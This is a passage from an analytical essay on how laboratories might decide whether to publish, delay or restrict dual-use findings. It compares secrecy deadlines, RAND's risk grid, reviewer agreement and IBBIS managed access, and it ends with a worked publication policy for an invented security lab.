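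Fully explaining why it used the clause may reveal the secret, but the laboratory could announce at once that it had used the clause and give its reasons later. Explaining a decision to publish is useful too. In *Making Security Viral*, Mackelprang, Adamala and colleagues recommend that any paper on reconstructing a dangerous virus describe its security review. They concede that these descriptions could attract the wrong readers or look like boilerplate, but they think future reviewers could learn from them.

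### Secrecy with an end date

Patent secrecy orders last one year, but officials renew nearly all of them. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest tying the end of secrecy to an event instead in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. Under their "responsive release" plan for AI laboratories, researchers with a dual-use finding write a paper, timestamp it, and store it in an encrypted private archive with a short statement of why they held it back. When another team publishes something sufficiently similar, the researchers release their paper too. If no one does within a set time, they may publish anyway.

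The timestamp gives researchers some credit for a discovery they kept secret. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. Wasil and colleagues admit that researchers would still lose some credit, since two papers in quick succession would probably split the citations. They also admit that someone has to judge what counts as similar, and that the plan could delay findings that improve safety. They suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption.

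Waiting until a rival publishes is sensible, because secrecy then loses much of its value. But the withheld paper may contain details that the rival left out, so it still needs a check before release. The time limit is less convincing, because it gives researchers an option to publish, and an author biased toward publishing will usually take it.

For a finding with no remedy, an end date could instead force a new decision. The secrecy would end unless someone explained in writing what they were still waiting for. With a software flaw, they might be waiting for plants to finish installing the repair. For the laboratory's method, "no repair exists" would justify secrecy forever, so the explanation should also name an event that would end the secrecy, such as a rival's publication.

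### Who has to make the case, and to whom?

When there is little evidence, most cases end in the default outcome. The default also determines who has to do the work and who bears the delay, as it did for the tuberculosis researchers whose projects were suspended. A time limit on the reviewer helps, like the 60 days the government had to review Leonard Adleman's cryptography results. Letting authors publish once the time runs out is reasonable when a mistaken release would do limited harm, but not when a committee's missed deadline could release instructions for making a dangerous virus.

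An advance rule can also name who will decide and leave the decision to that person. The rule-writer then doesn't have to foresee the result, because the decision-maker can rule on whatever arises. In Lohmann's model, a government chooses a banker who is more cautious than itself, and a laboratory could likewise choose an outsider who leans slightly towards withholding. In the earlier model of release, replacing an author whose bias towards publishing is 0.35 with an outsider whose bias towards secrecy is 0.2 would cut the average loss from 0.094 to 0.035. This holds only if the outsider knows as much as the author, which is rare. The design also fails if others can remove the decision-maker after an unpopular ruling, as happened to most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman.

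The microbiologists Imperiale and Relman (2017) apply this design to biology in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*. They ask what could fill the gap in American policy between open publication and classification.

| Question | Imperiale and Relman's answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides what to restrict? | A group of scientists, policy and security experts, and members of the public |
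| Who holds the information? | Preferably not a government, perhaps a body linked to scientific societies |
| Who gets access? | Health and security agencies, and scientists who could use it to increase the benefits or reduce the risks |
| By what mechanism? | Left open, though US rules on sensitive unclassified information may help |

They don't say exactly what would trigger a restriction. They regard some experiments as clearly unacceptable, such as trying to make HIV spread through the air, but think the line for others depends on the field, the available countermeasures and even the politics of the day. Their plan therefore relies heavily on the group's judgment. They want scientists abroad to trust the group, but they expect all its members to need a national security clearance, which would exclude many of the people who could earn that trust.

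Imperiale and Relman also answer three objections. The first is that dangerous findings are rare enough to handle one at a time. They reply that such findings will become more common and that a single misuse could lead to rash, badly designed rules. The second is that nobody can control information today. They agree that complete control is impossible but would count a delay as a success. The third is that nobody has yet misused the controversial papers. They compare this to someone in 2000 dismissing the danger of hijacked airliners because nobody had ever flown one into a building on purpose.

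### RAND's grid

RAND's framework, which Atanda and colleagues published in October 2025, fixes far more of the decision in advance. Its two forms take a research team about 30 minutes and an hour. On the second form, the team scores four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain) and four about consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set, converts the averages into two "anchored" scores, and uses them to find a cell on a five-by-five grid. Each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

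| Risk group | Set response |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is in the intermediate group. Most harmless projects never get that far, because a team that answers "no" to the first question on the first form can skip the form's other questions about hazards.

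The likelihood scale distinguishes poorly between unlikely events. RAND adapted it from a scale that American intelligence analysts use, merging seven bands into five, so the lowest score covers everything up to 20 per cent. Many feared harms from dangerous research probably fall in that range, so their group depends on the consequence score. Atanda and colleagues recommend extra care with unlikely but severe events, including calculating the expected harm directly.

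Averaging can also hide a problem. Likelihood scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2, but if they describe four separate routes to harm, the 5 matters more than all the others. The 5 matters little if the scores instead describe four obstacles that a malicious person must overcome.

The set responses also don't suit every surprise. If an unexpected result is placed in the critical group at the final assessment, it is too late to decide against doing the research. RAND would presumably share the result with very few people, but the grid doesn't specify that.

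The grid is the main consideration in RAND's publication decisions, but leadership makes the final decision. An "independent review entity" of internal and external experts can recommend anything from full publication to stopping the work, but leadership chooses when to convene it and may ignore its advice. Leadership can also depart from the grid with little consequence. The framework suggests that institutions keep an internal log of decisions and consider publishing anonymous summaries. If RAND had to publish how often it departed from the grid, leadership would have a stronger reason not to depart from it.

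### Writing down the plan first

RAND's first form also asks researchers how they plan to share what they find. At the end of the project, reviewers compare the team's final answers with its original ones. Social scientists similarly register the plan for an experiment before they see the data.

Recording an intention takes very little effort and doesn't bind anyone, but it makes a change of mind visible. Suppose a researcher wrote in January that she would withhold a method, and in June she wants to publish it. She may have learned that the method is harmless, or she may just want the paper. Because of the record, she has to explain what changed, and a reviewer can check her explanation.

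The record is useless if it is vague enough to fit any outcome. RAND also points out that teams can save time on the final forms by copying their earlier answers, but copied answers will match perfectly and the reviewers will learn nothing. It would be better for the team to complete the final forms without looking at the first ones.

### Would two honest reviewers agree?

Atanda and colleagues tried out their questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but they do not report how often two people chose the same scores. Other evidence suggests that disagreement would be common. The American biosecurity board split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's bird flu paper, and Mackelprang and colleagues write that informed people "may, and do, reasonably come to different conclusions" about such risks.

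Suppose an honest reviewer picks the right score 60 per cent of the time and otherwise scores one point too high or too low, equally often. Two such reviewers would give the same likelihood score 44 per cent of the time, and would agree on both likelihood and consequences only 19 per cent of the time. They would agree on the risk group more often, since neighbouring cells can belong to the same group. But near a boundary between groups, one reviewer could recommend publishing without the methods while the other recommended no public release.

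Adding reviewers would reduce errors. Mackelprang and colleagues want three to five security reviewers for papers that explain how to build dangerous viruses, so that one or two opinions don't settle a decision with global effects. With the error rates above, the middle score would be right 79 per cent of the time with three reviewers and 88 per cent with five. These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, so reviewers should score a paper before they discuss it.

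At RAND, researchers score their own work first. An author who wants to publish will tend to score the risk low, perhaps without noticing, and those scores may influence anyone who sees them. An outsider should therefore score the finding without seeing the author's scores. If the two sets of scores differ widely, that is a good reason to convene the review body.

### Managed access in practice

Sharing results only with selected people requires someone to hold the material and vet applicants. In the bird flu case, nobody was both able and willing to do this. A paper that *Science* published on 2 October 2025 avoided this problem.

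The paper concerned the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere had found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the software missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team borrowed its approach from software security. The team worked confidentially with partners for ten months to develop tests and fixes, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes.

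The team still had to decide what to do with its data and code. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness to make the work reproducible, while others urged restraint. The team placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

Researchers who want access must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and approved users sign agreements that forbid them to disclose what they receive. The terms set no fixed date for release, but allow IBBIS to release material when the risk subsides. They also provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid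 for an endowment to keep the scheme running indefinitely.

This resembles what Imperiale and Relman proposed eight years earlier, with a holder outside government and an expert group that decides on access. But the experts are specialists, and Microsoft's account doesn't mention members of the public, an appeal for rejected applicants or a time limit for decisions.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes six organisations that use or are considering managed access. One, which NTI doesn't name, has material that closely matches the *Science* study. That organisation was still drafting its user agreements when NTI described it. It expected to need staff time for every applicant, and possibly to pay legal fees for the agreements and export controls.

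Among the other five organisations, a small foundation had no formal way to vet strangers because it had mostly dealt with people it already knew. Staff at a US national laboratory had a much easier time because the government sponsor had told them to restrict their model. Several interviewees had to negotiate with publishers, since most journals expect authors to share data and tools openly. NTI also found that many organisations judged risk ad hoc and with little guidance, so a tier may reflect one group's guess.

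There is some later evidence that the IBBIS scheme is useful. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up study from July 2026, also withholds its supplementary data and directs applicants to IBBIS, so the team reused the arrangement within a year of inventing it for one paper. There don't seem to be public figures on how many people have applied, how long they waited or how many the committee refused. Without them, outsiders can't easily judge whether the vetting works, or even tell whether the committee approves everyone or only people it knows.

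Each additional approved user is another person who could leak. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, each holder of a secret has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping it. The chance of at least one leak is 92 per cent with 500 holders and 39 per cent with 100. Wasil and colleagues give 60 per cent for 100 holders, but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks. The IBBIS scheme is less exposed than this example suggests because companies adopted the repairs before publication, a protection that the invented laboratory's method lacks.

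### A policy for the invented laboratory

The laboratory could combine most of these designs in one paragraph:

> Before a project starts, the staff write down what they expect to find and what they intend to release, and give a copy to a panel of three outsiders. The laboratory publishes each flaw 90 days after telling the vendor or, if the vendor releases a repair within those 90 days, 90 days after the repair. It tests each new method once, on ten unfamiliar products. If the method finds serious flaws in fewer than three of them, the staff may publish it. Otherwise only defenders approved by the panel may use it, and every year the panel must end this restriction or state in writing what would end it. The laboratory withholds any other result that might help an attacker until the panel rules on it, which the panel must do within 60 days. The panel also settles doubts about what these rules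 mean, and its members vote separately before they confer. If the panel misses a deadline, the restriction stays and the laboratory announces the delay. The director may depart from a rule only if two panel members agree, and must announce the exception within a week and explain it once it is safe to do so. Changes to this policy apply only to projects that start later.

Suppose the staff find a flaw in a pump controller, as they expected. If the vendor releases a repair on day 70, the laboratory publishes on day 160, giving plants three months to install it. If the vendor does nothing, the laboratory publishes on day 90. Neither case requires a meeting, but a vendor with a good excuse has to persuade the director and two outsiders.

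The second result is borderline. A new method finds flaws in three of the ten products, but attackers can exploit one of the flaws only if they are already inside the plant's network. Staff who want to publish call that flaw minor, which would bring the count down to two. The panel members vote separately. Two call the flaw serious, so the laboratory restricts the method.

A count of two wouldn't have proved the method safe, because a method that finds serious flaws in 30 per cent of all products would score below three on 38 per cent of such tests. The policy allows only one test because staff could otherwise repeat it until they got the result they wanted. Even a method that finds serious flaws in half of all products would have a 25 per cent chance of scoring below three at least once in five tests.

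Nobody foresaw the third result, in which the staff discover that they can combine public documents to tell which plants have not installed a repair. No vendor can fix this, and the ten-product test doesn't apply, because the problem isn't a flaw in a product. The policy doesn't cover this case, but it specifies who will decide, by when, and what happens until then. The panel might have the laboratory warn the plants privately and publish the general finding once they have installed the repair. Sixty days is a long time for an exposed plant to wait, so the director could ask two panel members to approve the warnings immediately.

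All this depends on someone recognising that the result is new. Staff in a hurry could describe it as a list of flaws, start the 90-day clock and then publish. The best protection against that is the record they made before the project. The record contains nothing like this result, so a panel member who compares it with the draft paper can see that the 90-day rule was written for something else.
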